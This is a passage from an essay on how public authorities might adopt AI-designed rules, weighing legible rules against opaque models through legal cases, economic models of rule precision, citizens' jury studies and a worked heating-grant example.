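An agency can reply that a rule may be justified on its merits whatever its origin. Legislators pass bills that lobbyists drafted, and nobody thinks that makes the laws invalid. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that American agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments, largely settle a rule before the public comments on it, and use the final text to protect the rule against lawsuits. On this view, AI changes the scale and speed of these practices. The census decision also gives the reply some support, because the Court saw nothing wrong with an agency head arriving with a policy in mind and having staff work out its legal basis.

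The reply is sound if officials really adopt the rule for the reasons they publish. One test is whether they would have dropped the rule if those reasons had failed, since an agency that would keep its rule whatever the evidence showed cannot honestly call the evidence its reason. The heating statement makes this easy to check. The city has committed to removing the insulation condition if the gain turns out to be below €25, so its estimate of the gain clearly matters to the decision.

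The process that DOGE proposed would do badly on this test. Ascher and Lewis report that it allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal to remove a regulation, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Hardly anyone could discover in that time that the reasons were wrong. Ascher and Lewis also note that a model prompted to defend a position may be unable to question it, whereas even an opinionated official can change their mind. But they accept that such rubber-stamping may be unrealistic, and DOGE's own former general counsel has written that agencies will still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

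Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, goes further and argues that many decisions need a human to do the reasoning. He relies on the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider representations about a sacred site but read only a summary. The court held that the minister had to know what the representations said and could not depend on someone else's assessment of them. That duty came from a particular statute, and American law puts more weight on the explanation than on the official's thinking. A duty to think is also hard to enforce, since a court cannot easily tell whether someone read a file carefully. Still, an authority could voluntarily require the responsible official to read the main objections in full.

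The reply also has a weakness that careful review does not remove. Many different rules can score about equally well, so good reasons for a rule are not necessarily reasons to prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose two heating rules were both worth about €3,550, and a model proposed the one that happened to favour one district. Officials could check that rule thoroughly and find every published reason true, yet still not have explained why that district did better. *FAR from the APA* raises a related concern, that an agency may unknowingly rely on an improper factor because its model did. A legible rule helps because people can see its conditions, but they still wouldn't know which equally good rules the model never proposed.

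The authority can address this by searching for close alternatives to the rule itself, publishing them with their effects on different groups, and explaining its choice among them. The origin of the rule then matters much less. It is an incomplete answer for the authority to defend only the merits of the rule that the model suggested.

### Letting a chatbot explain a complex rule

An authority might avoid the trade-off by keeping the complex rule and having a chatbot explain it to each person. Residents would ask the chatbot whether they qualify and why, and the city would recover the €150 per 100 households that it gave up.

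Lawmakers have traditionally had to choose between precise rules, such as a speed limit, and vague standards, such as a duty to drive safely. Rules are easy to follow but fit some situations badly. Standards fit more situations, but people cannot be sure in advance what they require. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) predicts that lawmakers will be able to set a goal and let a machine turn it into a "microdirective", a simple instruction for one person in one situation. A driver might see a speed limit calculated for the current road and weather, and would need to know only that number, even though the law behind it could be extremely complex.

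In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat similarly argue that uniform rules are often crude because people differ in skill, risk and need. A safer driver might get a higher speed limit, and product warnings could focus on the dangers that matter to the person reading them.

Under these proposals, people know what to do, which may be most of what a driver wants from a speed limit. The proposals help much less when the city has refused someone's application. "You do not qualify" is clear, but the resident cannot check it or compare it with a neighbour's result. People also need to plan. A household deciding whether to buy a poorly insulated house would want to know what the rule will require next year, and a directive based on today's data may not show that.

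When the chatbot's explanation is separate from the rule, the two may also differ. In *Simplexity* (2017), Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied the plain-language publications of the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. The title is their term for a simple official explanation of complex law that neither simplifies the law nor tells readers about the complexity. They found publications that presented contested law as settled, added the agency's own interpretation, or left out exceptions. Some of these departures favoured the government and others favoured taxpayers. Blank and Osofsky accept that plain explanations are useful and may help people comply. But people with expert advisers can get advice that goes beyond the simple version, while everyone else tends to rely on it.

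In Casey and Niblett's scheme, the directive is the law for the person who receives it, so it cannot misstate the law in this way. An authority could try to copy this by making the chatbot's answers binding, but it would then have to honor every grant promised by mistake, and nobody could tell from the published rule what the law was.

If the answers are not binding, the person who relied on them may bear the loss. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired welder asked federal staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him outdated information, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover the money, because the statute did not allow the payment. A chatbot could repeat a mistake like that thousands of times before anyone noticed.

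Chatbots are more useful for explaining a legible rule. They can translate it, answer follow-up questions and help people find the right documents. The city could test one by inventing 10,000 households, asking it about each, and comparing its answers and reasons with the published rule. An ordinary calculator should do any arithmetic, since it gives the same result every time.

With the 40-fact black box, the city could still test whether the chatbot reports the right decision. Testing the explanation would be much harder, because the city has no readable rule to compare it with. If the chatbot told a resident that the age of their boiler had decided the case, neither the resident nor the city could easily check whether that was true.

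## Deciding who chooses between simplicity and performance

In its statement of reasons, the city accepted a loss of €150 per 100 households so that residents could check their own entitlement to a heating grant. The council had to judge whether this was worthwhile, because data can show how much performance is lost under each rule but not how much a readable rule is worth to the people it binds.

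Somebody makes this judgement even if nobody discusses it. Suppose the city had asked its developer for "a simple rule", and the developer had set the penalty λ at €600 per condition. After inspection costs, the insulation rule is worth €3,000 per 100 households and the two-condition rule €3,550. The penalty would reduce these values to €2,400 and €2,350, so the search would return the insulation rule. With λ at €500, they would be €2,500 and €2,550, and the two-condition rule would win. The council might not know that the developer's choice between €500 and €600 had decided whether 30 low-income households in every 100 got a grant.

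A depth limit has the same effect. The length limits in the studies by Zhang and by Jung and colleagues were reasonable for research, but an authority that copies one into its own search lets someone else decide how much performance its citizens will give up.

### What detail costs

Long before AI systems could write rules, lawyers were asking how detailed a rule should be. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, judges a rule by three qualities. It is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people who use it, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the rulemaker wants. A legible rule must be transparent and accessible, while congruence is close to performance on the objective.

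The rule that stopped airline pilots from flying at 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" sounds more congruent, but people would disagree about what it means. The authority could instead publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. These might be transparent and congruent, but they would be laborious to use. AI-proposed rules tend to resemble the tables. Diver doubts that adding exceptions would solve this. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague, and one for pilots who can lift a certain weight is clear but doesn't test whether they can fly safely.

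An authority could measure all three qualities by giving a sample of people hypothetical cases. The share of answers that agree with each other measures transparency, the share that match the rulemaker's intended answers measures congruence, and the time people take measures accessibility. The comprehension test for the housing benefit could supply these figures at little extra cost, though Diver considers them only rough and expensive proxies for what matters.

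To compare rules, Diver adds up four kinds of cost:

- People may fail to comply, or spend money on evading the rule.
- The rule may cover cases it should leave out, or leave out cases it should cover.
- The authority has to gather evidence and get the people involved to agree.
- Officials and the public have to apply the rule and settle disputes about it.

A more precise rule usually takes more work to write and less to argue about later. Precision can also replace one kind of mistake with another, because officials are less likely to misread a precise rule but the rule itself can be wrong.

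Diver judged the American disability grid favourably, partly because its mistakes seemed to cluster near the border between people who can work and people who cannot. A mistake there does less harm than refusing someone who is plainly unable to work. An authority should also check how serious each of an AI-proposed rule's mistakes is, because the total loss does not show this. A loss of €150 could mean that 15 households each miss a benefit of €10, or that one household misses a benefit of €150. The authority can list the cases where the simple rule and the black box disagree and check how much is at stake in each.

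Kaplow (1995), in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, turned this kind of reasoning into an economic model. In simplified form, a further distinction is worth adding to a rule if

gain from better outcomes > extra cost of writing the rule + extra cost of learning it + extra cost of applying it.

People can avoid the burden of learning a rule by ignoring it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of detailed rules about which roads trucks may use for hazardous loads. Most drivers never carry such loads and will not read the rules, while the few who carry them regularly will study the rules. A complicated rule can therefore place little total burden on the public. Heavy spending on compliance does not prove that a rule is too complicated, since many people may have good reason to learn the details. The work of applying a rule is harder to avoid,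 because officials may have to examine the extra details even in cases where those details do not affect the outcome.

The model is mainly about rules that discourage harmful behaviour, and Kaplow notes that rules on eligibility for benefits are different. Precision is more valuable there because the decision directly determines what happens to the person, and it may matter less whether people knew the details in advance.

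Suppose the 40-fact model for heating grants requires each of the 100 households to spend 15 more minutes on a form, and the city values their time at €10 an hour. That costs €250, which is more than the €150 the model gains, so the simpler rule is better on cost alone. If the city already holds the 40 facts, the extra cost disappears. Tax software has similarly reduced the burden of complex rules. According to *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010), the US Congress could now adopt a schedule with hundreds of different rates, because taxpayers no longer do the sums by hand.

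The city would then have to decide whether letting residents check their own entitlement is worth €1.50 per household. It cannot use cost accounting to decide this unless somebody first puts a value on being able to check.

### What an explanation is worth

Philosophers disagree about whether people are owed an explanation for its own sake or only when it leads to better results. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews both positions.

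Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how a system of rules works so that they can pursue their own goals within it and challenge mistakes and unfairness afterwards. Seth Lazar argues that whoever governs others must do so legitimately. On his view, an opaque system that always reached the best outcome would still lack democratic legitimacy, because the people under it could not hold its power in check.

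Both arguments are stronger for public rules than for most commercial ones, because people can't switch to another tax authority. They rule out secret or incomprehensible rules, but they don't determine how simple a rule has to be, or what value λ should take. A household can plan around two conditions, and probably around six.

The main reply is that a less accurate rule hurts people. Alex John London makes this case about medicine, where a less accurate system leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for unnecessary tests. Doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone knew why they worked, so London sees no reason to demand more of AI.

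An authority can often identify the people harmed by a simpler public rule. If the city ran the 40-fact model alongside its published rule, it could list every household that the model would have helped and the rule refused. Households refused a heating grant lose some money and comfort, but patients refused donated lungs could die, and it would be hard to tell their families that the score had to be easy to add up. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem implies that the losses may also fall on people who are already disadvantaged.

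An opaque rule also harms people, but they are harder to identify. A wrongly refused household looks just like a rightly refused one, and nobody can read the model to tell them apart. Whoever chooses the rule may therefore give more weight to the known losers from a simple rule than to the unknown losers from a complex one.

Buijsman argues that explainable systems are often the better choice on results alone, because a more accurate system does not always lead to more accurate decisions. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. The advice did not help because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applicants with an AI assistant. Those whose assistant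 was 85% accurate did worse than those whose assistant was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. Opaque systems also make mistakes harder to correct, because people need to see a system's reasoning to dispute it.

The experiments concern AI that advises a person. If a computer applies a rule with no official involved, nobody can trust its advice too much or too little, so only the argument about correcting mistakes remains. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these problems, its results give no reason to reject it. In experiments, the common methods of explaining a black box have done little to improve people's decisions, so the argument supports readable rules more than it supports adding explanations to unreadable ones.

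His solution is to keep opaque AI out of decisions that someone will have to explain. He describes a health insurer whose AI system pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who examine them without its help, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons. A legible rule designed by AI also meets this standard, because officials can explain each decision without referring to the system that found the rule.

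The city could combine the two ideas by applying its published rule and using the 40-fact model to select some of the refused households for an official to review. This might recover part of the €150. However, a household that wasn't selected could ask why its neighbour was, and the city would again have to explain the model.

### What people choose when asked

The most detailed evidence on what the public wants comes from two citizens' juries held in Coventry and Manchester in early 2019. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses, deliberate and answer a question about public policy. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, commissioned these two juries with a health research centre. Each had 18 members, who broadly resembled the population of England and received £500 for five days' work. According to the Jefferson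 Center, an American organisation that helped design the juries, the jurors first learned about AI and the law, then heard one expert argue for performance and another for explanation.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report how the jurors voted in four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer them a rehabilitation programme. In each, the jurors chose one of three systems.

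| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Below human experts | Full | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| Random forest | Equal to human experts | Partial | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| Deep learning | Above human experts | None | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

A full explanation always let someone trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, while a partial one showed which facts mattered but not how they mattered.

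The jurors' reasons help explain the large differences. For kidney transplants, they thought patients mainly needed to know they had been matched, and that a more accurate system would waste fewer organs. For recruitment, they doubted that there was a single best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In the criminal justice case, some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all, and one wrote that accuracy mattered less because the data were "so subjective anyway". The jurors therefore cared most about explanations when the person affected could act on them, or when the jurors distrusted the accuracy figure. A benefit rule could meet both conditions, but the juries did not consider one.

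The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give the jurors a clear choice, and the levels did not necessarily reflect how real systems perform. The votes therefore show only what people would give up if they had to. In the bail study, for example, the short table did about as well as the black box, so a jury would not have had to choose between accuracy and explainability. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. Van der Veer and colleagues note that the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a stroke charity worker, but in the other two cases they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from people the systems would assess.

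Larger surveys show a similar conflict. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. When asked only how important it was for an AI system to be explainable, people rated it as more than moderately important, even for systems described as 90% accurate. Ratings were highest for parole decisions and lowest for organising photos. People also valued explanations more when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

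The researchers then gave people a slider that ran from a completely accurate system with no explanation to a completely explainable one with no accuracy. On average, people now leaned towards accuracy, and more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made people value explanations more in the earlier studies. This increase was extremely small when each person saw only one version of a case. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive. The slider's endpoints were also extreme, and hardly anyone would want a rule with no accuracy.

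People's answers therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded. van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody had told the doctors that it might be less accurate. Likewise, an authority that asks residents whether they want a rule they can understand will learn almost nothing, because nearly everyone will say yes.

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, put 468 people in the position of an organisation choosing a system. As in the juries, people favoured accuracy more in medicine than in hiring, finance or law. Describing a system by how often it was right, rather than how often it was wrong, affected how trustworthy it seemed but not what people chose. Telling people they would have to justify their decision did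 not change their choices either. This suggests that a duty to record reasons may not change what officials choose, though an online experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a real hearing.

People may also be willing to pay for simplicity. In Benzarti and Wallossek's survey in *Rising Income Tax Complexity*, most US taxpayers said they would pay for a simpler tax system and for tax returns pre-filled by the government. But a pre-filled return saves time without making the rules easier to read, so people may partly want convenience.

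### Who could make the choice

A legislature has the strongest claim to choose, because voters can remove its members, but it usually lacks the time and data to compare dozens of candidate rules. Diver also expects legislatures to favor vague laws, because it is hard for many members to agree and other bodies bear the burden of enforcement. A legislature is better placed to settle a few important points, such as the objective, the facts a rule may use and the largest acceptable loss in performance. In 2007 Congress raised the pilots' age limit from 60 to 65, which changed who could fly but left the rule just as simple.

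The agency that will run the rule knows the most about the data and about how officials work, but it gives more weight to its own burdens than to other people's. Diver gives examples of this bias leading to both detailed rules and vague ones. Soon after its creation, the US workplace safety agency turned thousands of detailed voluntary industry guidelines into binding rules. This gave it quick results, but many of the rules fitted badly. The broadcasting regulator kept its criteria for renewing television licences vague, which protected the stations that already had them. Between 1961 and 1978, competitors forced only 17 hearings.

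AI may strengthen this bias. When an agency has a computer apply a 40-fact model, the extra complexity adds almost no work for the agency but burdens residents who cannot check their results. In *The Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, Richard Epstein warns against giving too much power to officials, whose motives and abilities are also imperfect, and argues that simple traditional rules often work better. He is mainly concerned with private disputes, but the warning also applies to an agency that chooses how closely the public can check its work.

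Courts are independent and can reject a bad choice, but they are poorly placed to find the best one. A judge usually sees one person's case and has to imagine how the rule treats everyone else. Diver therefore advises courts to generally defer to agencies, but to look harder at rules that burden people who cannot easily organise, such as benefit claimants.

A citizens' panel is a good adviser but a poor final authority. Its members have no budget to protect and no method to sell, and the 2019 juries suggest that they can learn enough in a week to give considered reasons. But they are unelected, cannot be removed, and depend on what the organisers show them. Small panels can also reach different results from the same materials. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the random forest.

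The developer understands the trade-off between size and performance better than anyone else, because its search produces it. But the developer answers only to its client, and it may favour a size limit that makes its method look good. The developer should calculate the options and let someone else choose.

The law also restricts who may choose. In the United States, Congress can leave a decision to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it, a test from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). The test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it in only two cases, both in 1935. The statute's wording can matter more. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court held that an agency required to set air quality standards that protect public health could not consider the cost of meeting them. An agency whose statute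 names a single goal might likewise have no power to choose a simpler rule that achieves less of that goal.

American law is stricter about private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies, because the company only advised and the regulator decided. A developer may therefore propose a depth limit, but an official with legal authority should be the one to adopt it, knowing what it does.

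German law requires more from the legislature. Under Article 80 of the Basic Law, a statute that lets the government issue regulations must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power, and the Federal Constitutional Court requires parliament to decide essential matters itself. In 2017 the court applied this to scarce university places in medicine, holding that the legislature had to determine the kinds of selection criteria, although universities could work out some of the details. By the same reasoning, a German ministry could probably choose how many questions a decision tree contains, but not add a new kind of fact to a rule that allocates something as important as a place to study medicine.

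Article 34 of the French Constitution requires tax rates to be set by statute. If a ministry received two AI-designed income tax schedules, one with three brackets and one with seven, it could recommend either, but parliament would have to choose.

### A menu of rules

None of the candidates has the knowledge, accountability and independence to make the choice well alone, but a procedure can divide the work among them. No authority appears to have followed the full procedure below. The committee that chose the weights for the American lung score came close, because it saw the effects of different weights before deciding.

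1. The accountable body, such as the city council, sets the objective and the facts that a rule may use.
2. The agency has the developer search for the best rule of each size, instead of fixing one penalty or depth limit.
3. The agency publishes a menu with the full text of each rule, its loss and the people who would lose most.
4. A panel of residents questions the agency and people who would lose under each rule, then recommends one and gives its reasons.
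5. The accountable body chooses, and records why, including why it departed from the panel's advice if it did.

The menu for the heating grants might look like this. The values are in euros per 100 households, after inspection costs. The fourth column shows the values if installers have exaggerated and a grant to a home that is only poorly insulated has a net benefit of 20 instead of 150.

| Who gets a grant | Value | Loss against the model | Value if installers exaggerate | Who loses most |
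|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (existing rule) | 1,800 | 1,900 | 500 | Taxpayers, who fund 40 grants that cost more than they are worth |
| Low-income households | 2,300 | 1,400 | 2,300 | 10 other households in poorly insulated homes |
| Poorly insulated homes | 3,000 | 700 | 1,700 | 30 low-income households in well-insulated homes |
| Households that meet either condition | 3,550 | 150 | 2,250 | A few households with unusual needs, such as a seriously ill member |
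| Households chosen by the 40-fact model | 3,700 | 0 | 2,400 | Households that the model wrongly refuses, which nobody can identify |

The panel can use the menu to discuss how much to rely on the installers' figures. If the figures are right, the two-condition rule is by far the best readable option. If they are badly wrong, the income rule is slightly better and needs no inspections. A cautious panel might recommend the income rule until the city has checked some heating bills, while another might accept the risk because a mistake would do little harm. The council could reasonably follow either recommendation.

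An agency can add other drawbacks to the menu. The 1983 guidelines of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, list nearly the same four as Diver: poor compliance, wrongly covered cases, the work of writing the rule and the work of applying it. ACUS also suggests when a precise rule is worth the effort, such as when many scattered offices will apply it or when the agency would otherwise have to keep explaining its policy. The results of the comprehension test belong on the menu too, since only half of residents may understand even a short rule.

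Whoever writes the menu can steer the choice by leaving out a good option or surrounding a favourite with bad ones. If the city had published only the income rule and the 40-fact model, readable rules would have seemed to cost €1,400. To guard against this, the agency should publish the best rule of every size and agree to score any other rule a resident or interest group submits.

The people who would lose under a rule may not take part in choosing it. Diver points out that pilots could organise against the age limit far more easily than passengers could organise to defend it. Low-income tenants are less likely than installers to turn up at a hearing. The agency can use its own data to find households that would lose under each rule and pay some of them to give evidence. This would also avoid the imbalance in the 2019 juries, where only the health cases had witnesses who spoke for the people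 affected.

The panel can choose only among rules that serve the stated objective. If its members think a euro matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, no rule on the menu will reflect that. The council should therefore let the panel question the objective before the search begins, or publish a second menu with a different weighting.

The council might also treat the vote as a formality and record whatever reasons its staff draft. A commitment the council could fail to keep, such as the city's promise to drop the insulation condition if the benefit proves too small, is harder to fake. Publishing the menu also carries a legal risk, because it gives challengers a list of alternatives that scored better. But American courts expect agencies to address obvious alternatives anyway, so hiding the list may only postpone the problem.

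A full panel would be excessive for minor rules. A city that retimes hundreds of traffic lights cannot convene residents for each junction. The council could instead give the agency standing permission to adopt any readable rule that keeps, say, at least 90% of the black box's gain over the existing rule and makes no group worse off by more than a set amount. The two-condition heating rule keeps 92%, so it would meet the first test. The insulation rule keeps 63% and would have to go to the council.
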